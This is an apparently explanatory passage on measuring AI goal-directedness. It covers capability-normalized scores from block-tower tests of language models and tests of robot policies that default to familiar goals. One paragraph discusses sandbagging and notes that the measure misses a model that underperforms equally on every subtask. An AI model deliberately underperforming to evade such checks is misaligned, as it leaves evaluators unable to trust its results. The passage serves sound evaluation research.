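- E[R_π] is the average return of the agent's actual policy, π.
- E[R_random] is the average return of a policy that picks its actions at random.
- E[R_full] is the average return of the best policy open to an agent with the same level of skill.

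Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Over many attempts, random choices give an average height of 14 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm. The tallest possible towers would average 19 cm, but the model's errors in measuring blocks would limit it to 18 cm. Its score is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5, so it achieved half of the improvement over chance that its skills allowed. Using 19 cm as the benchmark would give 0.4, which would count part of the model's limited skill as a lack of effort.

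A score of 1 means full use of the agent's capabilities, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means the agent did worse than chance. In this example, an agent that builds 18 cm towers scores 1, even though its performance isn't perfect.

The score is undefined when the agent's skills can't raise its performance above chance, because the denominator is then zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory deal with such cases, but the formula gives 0/0 for the stone. A denominator close to zero makes the score very sensitive to small changes in performance. If full use of the model's skills would give an average height of 14.2 cm and chance gives 14 cm, one extra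 millimetre raises the score by 0.5.

### Estimating what the agent could have done

A model could build a short tower because it measures poorly or because it measures too little, so Everitt and colleagues estimate capability from separate, smaller tests. In the simplest, Information Gathering, the model is asked for the tallest two-block tower but isn't told the heights of the blocks. The program draws each height at random between 5 and 10 cm. Each measurement returns the true height plus noise with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The model can measure as often as it likes and average the readings to reduce the error. For an 8 cm block, the typical error is 0.8 cm with one reading, 0.4 cm with four and 0.2 cm with 16.

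The method has six steps:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and do nothing else. Record the error in its answer, and repeat with other blocks.
2. Give the model the tower task, and record the blocks' true heights and the tower it builds.
3. Take the blocks from one of these tower attempts. Add to each true height an error picked at random from step 1.
4. Choose the two blocks that now appear tallest, and add up their *true* heights. The result is one simulated tower for a model that uses its full measuring skill.
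5. Add up the true heights of two blocks picked at random.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, average the results and calculate the score.

For example, suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm high and the errors are +0.1, −0.6 and +0.3 cm. The estimated heights are 9.1, 7.4 and 7.8 cm, so the simulation picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17 cm. Such mistakes don't lower the model's score, because the simulation makes them too.

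Chance and perfect performance are close together in this task. If block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, a random pair has an average combined height of 15 cm. The two tallest blocks average 16.25 cm combined when there are three to choose from and 17.5 cm when there are five. A difference of a few millimetres in average combined height can therefore change the score a lot.

Three further tasks need more skills:

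| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
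| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In the two tasks that involve building both towers, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The simulations for the longer tasks chain the errors together. For Cognitive Effort, the simulation draws as many arrangements as the model could generate, adds an evaluation error to each, picks the one that looks best and then applies a selection error.

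### What the block towers showed

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, and used 10,000 simulated rounds for each setting. They usually excluded runs that a model hadn't finished after about 100 steps, which happened mostly with the smaller models. They also excluded models trained to reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

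No model fully used its capabilities on Information Gathering or the Combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their apparent shortfalls may be due to statistical uncertainty. Many of the low scores probably arose because every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers anyway.

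The score can also be high when performance is imperfect. On Plan and Execute, no model built the best towers every time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built given arrangements almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the full task. They scored lower because their separate skills predicted better results than they achieved.

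A longer task also gives a model more text to keep track of, which can hurt its performance. To check whether this explained the gap, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models had at least as much text to handle as in the full task but generally did better, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some settings. Text length therefore doesn't explain most of the gap for these models, though nobody ran the control on the OpenAI or Anthropic models. Leading a model through the subtasks also removes the need to decide what to do next, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models had lacked effort or a good plan.

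Encouragement had a modest effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its performance on Information Gathering improved when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worsened when they told it that its answer didn't matter. The effect was strongest with five blocks. They report that the encouraged model still fell far short of what its skills allowed. This is in some tension with their main results, in which the same model used nearly all of its capability on this task.

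The models' ranking was fairly similar across the four tasks. It was also similar, except for the Gemini models, in a separate test where a 15-block tower collapsed and the models could choose whether to rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is limited because the four tasks share several subtasks and all involve blocks.

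These results are weak evidence about current models. The forum post *GDM paper*, a commentary on the study, points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored above 95%, which leaves little room to detect improvement. But models can still clearly underuse their capability on other tasks. In a small test from *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), a DeepSeek model wrote about 130 words when asked for 1,000, but about 712 when the prompt was more detailed. If the score depended only on length, with a baseline of zero words, the model would score at most 130/712, or 0.18, on the original prompt.

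### When the capability estimate is wrong

The score depends on the predicted return, which is reliable only if, among other things, the agent knows how to combine the subtasks. Otherwise, it can do its best at every step and still get a low score. Everitt and colleagues read the models' transcripts and found that they nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before arranging them. But in the three tasks with two towers, all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

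This assumption is less safe for robots. In Li's tests, π0 mostly failed to combine skills that it had. An estimate based on its separate skills would be too high, so π0 would seem to be performing below its capability. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) likewise treats learning to combine skills as a separate problem from learning each one. If the agent can't combine its skills, its low score reflects a missing capability and isn't evidence of default-goal collapse.

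The method also assumes that an agent needs less motivation for a subtask than for the whole task. If the earlier model, which could build 18 cm towers but builds 16 cm ones, is just as careless when estimating single heights, the simulation will also predict about 16 cm, and the model's score will be 1. A low score is therefore better evidence of unused capability than a high score is of full effort. *GDM paper* suggests using the measure to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The measure could catch a model that sandbags only on the full task, but would miss one that sandbags equally on the subtasks.

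If the agent tries harder on the full task, its score can exceed 1. Suppose careless estimates lead to a predicted height of 16 cm, but the model builds the tower more carefully and reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14) / (16 − 14) = 1.5. An agent can't use more than all of its capability, so the prediction must have been too low. The larger task may have been more motivating, or it may have let the model notice and correct an earlier mistake. With few attempts, a score slightly above 1 may be due to chance.

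The last assumption is that the subtasks cover every skill the task needs. The simulation for Information Gathering includes errors in estimating heights but assumes that the model then always picks the right two blocks and stacks them successfully. This assumption is reasonable for a language model that only has to type a command. For a robot arm that sometimes drops blocks, the prediction would be too high and the score too low, however hard the robot tried. *GDM paper* adds that the method works only when performance on the whole task can be calculated from performance on its parts.

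A tester needs assumptions however much behaviour they collect. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for inferring what people want from what they do. It models a person as a planner, p, that turns a reward function, R, into a policy: p(R) = π. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. If the invented robot always brings the red box, it could have a good planner and a reward for bringing the red box, a planner that always makes the worst choice and a reward for avoiding the red box, or a planner that fetches the red box whatever the reward. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd pairs can be at least as simple as the sensible one.

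The subtask tests also measure behaviour, so this result applies to them. Everitt and colleagues can conclude more because they assume that the agent tries on easy subtasks and keeps the same skills in the full task. Both assumptions are plausible, and a tester can look for signs that they fail, but the data alone can't establish them.

### Measures that leave capability out

Many measures of goal-directedness assess only how well an agent pursues its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim report by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), explicitly includes competence in its definition. They tested models on simulated negotiations and business decisions to find out how dangerous a model with a bad goal would be. Including competence suits that purpose, because an incompetent agent poses less danger, but it makes the measure unsuitable for finding out why an agent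 failed.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To measure its goal-directedness, they consider a family of model mice that want the cheese and differ in how reliably they choose the better direction. The probability that a model mouse takes action d is proportional to

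exp(β × expected utility of d).

With β at zero, the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it goes for the cheese more reliably. The value that best fits the real mouse gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The score is the average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, minus the average for random guessing:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

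A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

This measure can be used to identify a mouse that pursues cheese imperfectly, but not to find out why the pursuit is imperfect. Suppose one mouse goes the right way only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, and another always knows where the cheese is but also goes the right way only 80% of the time because it wanders off. Both score 0.19. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, with success rate as the return, the mouse with the poor nose scores (80 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1 and the wandering mouse scores (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. Rajcic and Søgaard criticize MacDermott and colleagues' measure for not separating having a goal from being able to reach it, and Arghal and colleagues also name capability as a confounder of behavioural measures.

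Goal difficulty also affects the measure. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, an optimal agent's score fell because more policies would do well by chance. An agent could therefore pursue a familiar goal and a held-out goal perfectly, yet score lower on the familiar one because it is easier. Dividing the score by the agent's estimated capability makes results on goals of different difficulty easier to compare.

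### Applying the score to held-out goals

Everitt and colleagues did not test held-out goals, so applying their method to the invented robot is an extension. The tester can divide "fetch the green box" into three stages: moving the gripper to the box, lifting it and carrying it to the user. The tester can test each stage separately by starting the robot with the earlier stages already complete. Suppose the defaulting robot succeeds in 98% of trials at the first stage with the red box out of sight, and in 96% at each of the other two. If success at one stage doesn't affect the next, it should deliver the green box in 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 90%, of trials.

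The robot delivers the green box in 20% of trials when the red one is next to it. Random arm movements would almost never deliver a box, so the robot's score is 20/90 = 0.22. The uninformed robot gets the same score if it is equally skilled. Random movement is therefore a poor baseline for robots, since a policy that ignores its instruction can score much higher than that. The same robot's performance without an instruction is a more informative baseline.

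| Robot | Green boxes delivered on request | Predicted from skills | Score with random baseline | Delivered without instruction | Score with no-instruction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Uninformed | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 20% | 0.00 |
| Defaulting | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 5% | 0.18 |

The unskilled robot scores 1 because it already does all it can. The other two could do more, but only the defaulting robot delivers more green boxes when asked. With real data, the difference between 0 and 0.18 might be too small to trust, so a comprehension check would still be useful.

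If the tester can remove the familiar object, they can use a competence probe for the whole held-out goal instead of a prediction from separate stages. With a baseline of zero, dividing Fang and colleagues' CF-Spatial results before the removal by those after it gives scores of 0.45 (24.4/54.4) for π0.5, 0.67 for π0 and 0.08 for OpenVLA-OFT. If removing the object also made the tasks physically easier, the true scores are higher. Testing the stages separately is more useful when the familiar object can't be removed.

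Multiplying the success rates of the stages may overestimate what the robot can do. It might lift the green box reliably from a convenient starting position but arrive at an awkward angle when it has to reach the box first. A matched-difficulty control, which is a familiar goal that demands the same skills and effort, can reveal this. The tester uses the same method to predict how often the robot will fetch a red box of the same weight and width on request. If the robot delivers it in 90% of trials, as predicted, the three stages probably cover everything that both tasks require. If it delivers the red box in only 60%, the prediction was too high, and part of the shortfall with the green box probably has the same explanation.

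A low score doesn't show what the agent did instead. A robot that delivers 20 green boxes and otherwise sits still would also score 0.22. The tester should therefore score the same trials against the familiar goal, by dividing the number of red boxes delivered after requests for green by the number the robot could have delivered. The defaulting robot scores 60/90 = 0.67, and the idle robot scores zero. The unskilled robot also scores 0.67 for red, because it grabs the red box after dropping the green one. But it scores 1 for green, so its red deliveries aren't evidence that it prioritized the red box.

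MacDermott and colleagues' measure can help a tester identify the goal by comparing how well several candidate goals predict behaviour. If delivering green, delivering red and delivering nothing count as three options, the invented robot's 20, 60 and 20 trials give a score of about 0.15 for "deliver the red box" and 0.04 for "deliver the green box". The green score is positive because the robot delivers green *less* often than chance, and reliably avoiding a goal also raises the score. Red is clearly the better explanation of the deliveries. But all three robots get the same two scores, so the tester still needs separate evidence of what each could do.

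The list of candidate goals should include more than the obvious one. GPT-4o did poorly in Arike and colleagues' business simulation when the most profitable choice was illegal or against company values, and they suggest its training to avoid harm was responsible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility in their tests, since developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once might be trying to finish quickly, which a tester could examine by also scoring each attempt on how few steps it took.

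It is also possible to measure the strength of a default directly, by making the task so easy that skill hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this approach to measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. In one of their examples, a model has to choose the pot with more money, but it has a preference for red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. They model the probability of success as

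P = A × σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steep it is, and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely when θ lies between b_low and b_high, so both too little and too much of a tendency can cause failure.

Researchers used prompts to push six families of language models towards one tendency or its opposite, including preferences for red and blue. The tendencies they estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and did so more accurately when combined with measures of capability. A tester could repeatedly ask the invented robot for the green box while moving the red box further away. The distance at which the robot starts to bring the green box more often than the red one would show how strong its default is.

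## Mixed causes and falling back on a familiar goal

An agent may lack the skill for a held-out goal and also favour a familiar one. The case that is hardest to diagnose is when it heads for the familiar goal *because* it can't reach the held-out one. This isn't default-goal collapse, which requires that the agent could have reached the held-out goal, but the two can look exactly alike in a single trial. Whether it is goal misgeneralization depends on which of the two 2022 definitions one uses.

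### Defaulting with and without the skill

In the original example, the unskilled robot went to the green box, dropped it and then grabbed the red one, so a video of the trial would show what went wrong. But suppose another robot learned by trial and error, earned a small reward for delivering any box, and never managed to lift a wide one. It would learn to leave wide boxes alone. When a tester asks for the green box, which is wide, this *substituting robot* goes straight to the red box, just as the defaulting robot does.

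A robot's missing skill and its default can also be unrelated. Suppose the narrow-gripper robot, which can't lift the green box, would still fetch the red one if engineers fitted a wider gripper. Then its inability to lift the green box isn't why it fetches the red one.

Three changes to the test help to tell these robots apart:

| Change | Defaulting robot | Substituting robot | Narrow-gripper robot |
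|---|---|---|---|
| Put a thin handle on the green box | Still fetches red | Fetches green more often | Still fetches red |
| Remove the red box | Fetches green | Fails, or fetches another box it can lift | Fails |
| Give it a way to lift wide boxes, through training or a new gripper | Still fetches red | Fetches green more often | Still fetches red |

Removing the red box identifies the defaulting robot. The handle or the new skill then distinguishes the substituting robot, whose choice depends on what it can lift, from the narrow-gripper robot, whose choice doesn't.

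The handle test can mislead in both directions. The substituting robot may have learned to avoid anything wide, in which case it would ignore the green box even with a handle. A robot that can already lift the green box might switch to it because the handle makes it the easier of the two. The tester therefore still needs to try the green box alone. Teaching the skill has a similar weakness, since a robot that has learned to lift wide boxes may keep avoiding them out of habit. If it now fetches the green box when that is the only box, but the red one when both are there, it has become a defaulting robot.

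*LTM* (2026) tested whether real robots could move a given number of objects, from one to four, out of a box. π0.5, which had no memory of earlier moves, succeeded in 11.25% of trials, while a version with memory succeeded in 82.5%. Without memory, the robot tended to keep going until about as many objects remained as in a typical demonstration. It seems to have fallen back on this familiar result because it couldn't keep track of what it had done. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the pattern is an informal observation and the version with memory may differ in other ways.

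Fang and colleagues saw a similar failure that probably had a different cause. Their robot, running π0.5, had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for the apple alone, it often added the banana too. Memory is unlikely to be the problem, because the camera can show whether the apple is already on the tray. Strengthening the effect of the instruction made the robot stop after the apple more often, so it apparently had the skill to place the apple alone.

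### The full calculation for the invented robot

Real robots probably have several problems at once. Suppose the tester's robot is a mixture of the types above, and the tester runs each of four tests 100 times. The table also holds the unpractised blue box, the control for clutter.

| Requested box and scene | Delivered the requested box |
|---|---|
| Green, with all three boxes present | 20% |
| Red, with all three boxes present | 80% |
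| Green, with the red box removed | 50% |
| Green, with the blue box removed | 25% |

The red box is the matched-difficulty control, so it must have the same size, weight and shape as the green one. Whether a model has trained on an object is a poor guide to how hard that object is for it to handle. In INT-ACT, the benchmark by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned π0 put a carrot on a plate in 36% of trials and a Coke can in 74%, even though only the carrot appeared in its fine-tuning data.

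The tester can now divide up the robot's failures:

1. The robot delivers the matched red box in 80% of trials and the green box in 20%, so the shortfall is 60 points.
2. Removing the red box raises success on green from 20% to 50%, a gain of 30 points.
3. Removing the blue box raises it from 20% to 25%. If the two boxes get in the way equally, about 5 of the 30 points may come from having less clutter.
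4. The remaining 25 points depend on the red box in particular. They make up 25/60, or about 42%, of the shortfall.

With only 100 trials per test, the 42% is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 65%, and four times as many trials would narrow it to between 30% and 53%. The estimate would also be off if the red box blocked the arm more than the blue one. The tester can reduce that risk by swapping the boxes' positions between trials.

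The calculation shows why the default should not be blamed for all 60 failures in which the robot originally fetched the red box. Removing the red box added only 30 successes. Unless the removal also spoiled some trials that would have succeeded, the robot would have failed to deliver the green box in at least 30 of those 60 trials anyway. In those trials, it may have fallen back on the red box because it lacked the skill to deliver the green one.

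### Why the other 35 points don't prove inability

The red box leaves 35 points of the shortfall unexplained. Five of them disappear when the tester removes the blue box, so in those trials the robot can fetch the green box if it has more room. The other 30 are the gap between 50% on green with the red box gone and 80% on the matched control. Inability could explain all 30, but so could several other things.

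The default may persist after the red box is removed. Zhou and colleagues saw a robot arm close on the empty spot where a bottle had stood, and the hypothetical robot might likewise go to where the red box was. It might instead go for the blue box.

The robot may also have trouble connecting the word "green" with the box in view. Zhang and colleagues found that two robot models, π0.5 and π0, can make the same error for different reasons. They moved a wine bottle and measured attention, which indicates how strongly a model draws on each part of the image as it processes the bottle's name. Attention on the moved bottle rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5, but attention did not follow the bottle in π0. Both models mostly returned to the places where objects had stood in training, but only π0.5 seems to have kept the ability to find the objects by name. If π0's arm could have grasped the bottle, the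 model's problem was locating it. An engineer would need to repair that ability in π0, but in π0.5 would need to give the existing ability more influence over its actions.

A robot that reaches the right object and then fails may still have the skill it needs. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects by less than 20 cm, π0.5 always reached the right one but completed only 47.5% of the tasks. Their guidance, which involves no further training, raised this to 85%, so many of the failures that looked like a lack of skill had another cause.

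The tester would need direct evidence to conclude that the invented robot can't fetch the green box. For example, the tester could start some trials with the gripper already around the green box. If the robot drops it but holds the matched red box in the same test, the problem is probably the grip. Holding the green box would show that the grip works, and the tester could then examine how the arm reaches the box.

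### Why INT-ACT and LIBERO-CF point to different causes

Two benchmarks for VLAs seem to disagree about which cause is more common. In INT-ACT, fine-tuned π0 usually came close to the right object but often failed to finish the task. In Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed the scene's original task more than four times as often as the requested one. The difference could come from how the researchers scored the trials, which models they tested or what was in the scenes.

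The scoring explains some of the difference. In INT-ACT, the gripper only has to come close to the right object, while LIBERO-CF requires contact. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter measure when they reran π0.5 on three of LIBERO-CF's four suites. In tasks with a grasp, they counted only the object on which the gripper first closed. Their success rates were within half a point of the original ones, but their rates for reaching the right object were 4 to 9 points lower. A looser measure would probably raise the rates for reaching the right object, perhaps by more than the stricter one lowered them. But it wouldn't change how often π0.5 completed the original task, so the difference in behaviour is real.

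The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because π0 was tested on both benchmarks and was much better at finding the right object in INT-ACT. For INT-ACT, though, it was trained on BridgeV2, a large and varied dataset, while for LIBERO-CF it was trained on LIBERO, which has few tasks per scene.

Training can strongly affect a model's tendency to default. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of π0.5 while randomly leaving out the instruction. In the CF-Spatial suite, this copy completed the requested task in only 3.7% of trials and the original task in 86.5%, about 30 percentage points more than the standard version. INT-ACT's models also differed. When both objects in the instruction were unfamiliar, Magma approached the right one in 94% of trials and another VLA, SpatialVLA, in only 18%.

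For defaulting, an even more important difference is that INT-ACT's basic scenes offer no familiar object to fetch instead, while every LIBERO-CF scene supports a task the robot has practised. After Fang and colleagues removed the familiar objects from CF-Spatial, π0's results were close to its results with unfamiliar objects in INT-ACT.

Both patterns also appear in Fang and colleagues' tests with a real robot arm. They again trained π0.5 mostly on one familiar task per scene, with a single demonstration of each of the other tasks, and recorded what the arm moved toward in ten trials of each request.

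| Requested object | Familiar object | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for familiar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can of Fanta | Can of Coke | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Pringles | Roll of tape | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mustard | Roll of tape | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Left cup | Middle cup | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Right cup | Middle cup | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The Pringles trials resemble the INT-ACT results, because the robot usually went for the right object but failed to pick it up. The cup trials resemble the LIBERO-CF results, because the robot mostly took the familiar cup. The mustard trials contain both kinds of failure. The arm, the type of model and the scoring were the same in all the trials, so none of these can explain the contrast. With guidance, the robot went for the Pringles in all ten trials but picked them up in only four, which suggests a real problem with the grip. With only ten trials per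 request, small differences between rows could be due to chance, but the gap between the Pringles and the cups is large.

The scenes most likely account for most of the disagreement, and the training data for much of the rest. This is an interpretation, because neither team ran the same trained policy on both benchmarks. A researcher could test it by training INT-ACT's π0 on many extra demonstrations of one task in a scene with several objects, then asking for a different task there. If the explanation is right, π0 should start to default to the first task.

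### Goals between the intended and the familiar one

In the trials so far, the robot has pursued either the requested goal or the familiar one, but an agent can also learn something in between. Shah and colleagues found an example in Monster Gridworld, a small simulated world that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield when caught, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points, so the best policy is to concentrate on them only while monsters remain, and then on apples.

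Shah and colleagues trained one agent only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. An agent could do well in these episodes by always preferring shields or by preferring them only while monsters were present. When tested for 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, although they were now useless. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it still collected apples, whereas an agent that always preferred shields would have given up on them. Shah and colleagues conclude that its goal lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters were present. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to produce nearly the same behaviour as training on 200-step episodes.

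Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the agent collected some apples and picking up an apple takes much the same moves as picking up a shield. The shields are therefore a rough control matched for difficulty. But the agent receives no goal as an input. The experiment shows that a learned goal can be intermediate, but it doesn't show that this happens when a user requests a held-out goal.

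An intermediate average can also come from a mixture of behaviors. Shah and colleagues averaged over eight trained copies of the agent, with 100 episodes for each. If some copies always preferred shields and others behaved as intended, the average would still fall in the middle. Plotting each copy separately would show whether this happened. Robot experiments need the same check. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new instructions, its grasps spread around both the requested object and the familiar one, so the average grasp position could lie between them, where the gripper rarely closed.

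The strength of a default may also change with the situation. Shah and colleagues measured this in another small world, where an agent earns points by chopping down trees that grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Their "affinity" score has the same form as Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score, but a score of 1 means that the agent chops as fast as possible. They calculated it separately for each number of trees. After long training, the agent scored near zero with six or fewer trees left and much higher with seven or more, a difference that a single average would have hidden. A tester could likewise measure the invented robot's tendency to fetch the red box separately for each distance or weight of the green box, which might show that the robot defaults only when the green box is far away or heavy.

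### Habit or preference

One objection is that a robot arm may just be repeating a movement that used to end at the red box, rather than pursuing a familiar goal. Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as VLAs replaying memorized movements. If they are right, it is an overstatement to say that the robot prefers the red box.

Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition partly answers the objection, because a fixed movement that always ends with the red box is consistent with that goal as long as the box stays in place. But the two explanations predict different behaviour once something changes, and a label that fits only one arrangement of the table isn't very useful.

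Zhang and colleagues ran tests in which they moved objects and left the old places empty. π0-FAST first closed its gripper on the right object in 80% of trials when the object had moved less than 20 cm, in 50% between 20 and 30 cm, and in 3% beyond 30 cm. Pure repetition doesn't fully explain how VLAs move, because a recorded movement would have missed many of the nearby objects too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction sends the arm to a familiar area, where camera input helps it make local corrections. Consistent with this account, the part of π0.5 that plans movements pays less attention to the object when the gripper is far from it.

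Those trials tested how an arm reaches for an object that someone requested. To find out whether the invented robot pursues the red box as a default, the tester can block its usual route:

1. Put a low barrier between the arm and the red box, leave another way round, and ask for the red box. If the robot can't get round the barrier, the test won't work, because a later failure could just mean that it can't make detours.
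2. Keep the barrier in place and ask for the green box, whose route is clear.
3. Repeat the second step with the red box in a new position, so that the robot can't succeed by returning to the old one.

If the robot goes round the barrier and brings the red box, even from a new position, it is adjusting its movements to reach that box. If it pushes against the barrier or closes its gripper at the old position, a fixed habit is the better explanation. It may also fetch the green box, which would mean the default was too weak to persist when a small obstacle was in the way. The barrier should be unfamiliar, since a robot that has practised this detour could also be repeating it out of habit.

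A walking robot in *InfraVLA* (2026) passed a simple test of this kind. The researchers asked it to go to a traffic cone with a bin in the way, and then to a plant behind two warning signs. Both times, it walked around the obstacle and reached the object, although the demonstrations used to adapt it contained neither obstacle nor any detours. *InfraVLA* treats these trials as qualitative evidence, and there were only two. They show that a policy can find a new route to a requested goal, but not that it would do so for a default goal.

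*Cairn* (2026) introduces LIBERO-Shift, a robot-arm benchmark with moved objects and obstacles that force detours. A tester could adapt these scenes by blocking the way to the familiar object and requesting another one. The tester would have to switch off the paper's own method, which steers an existing VLA along learned routes. Otherwise, a successful detour might come from the added route planner and reveal little about what the VLA was pursuing.

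The answer affects how engineers can prevent the failure. A guard in front of the red box would stop a robot that only repeats a movement. But a robot that can find its way around the guard would still bring the wrong box, so the engineers would have to change how it chooses its target.
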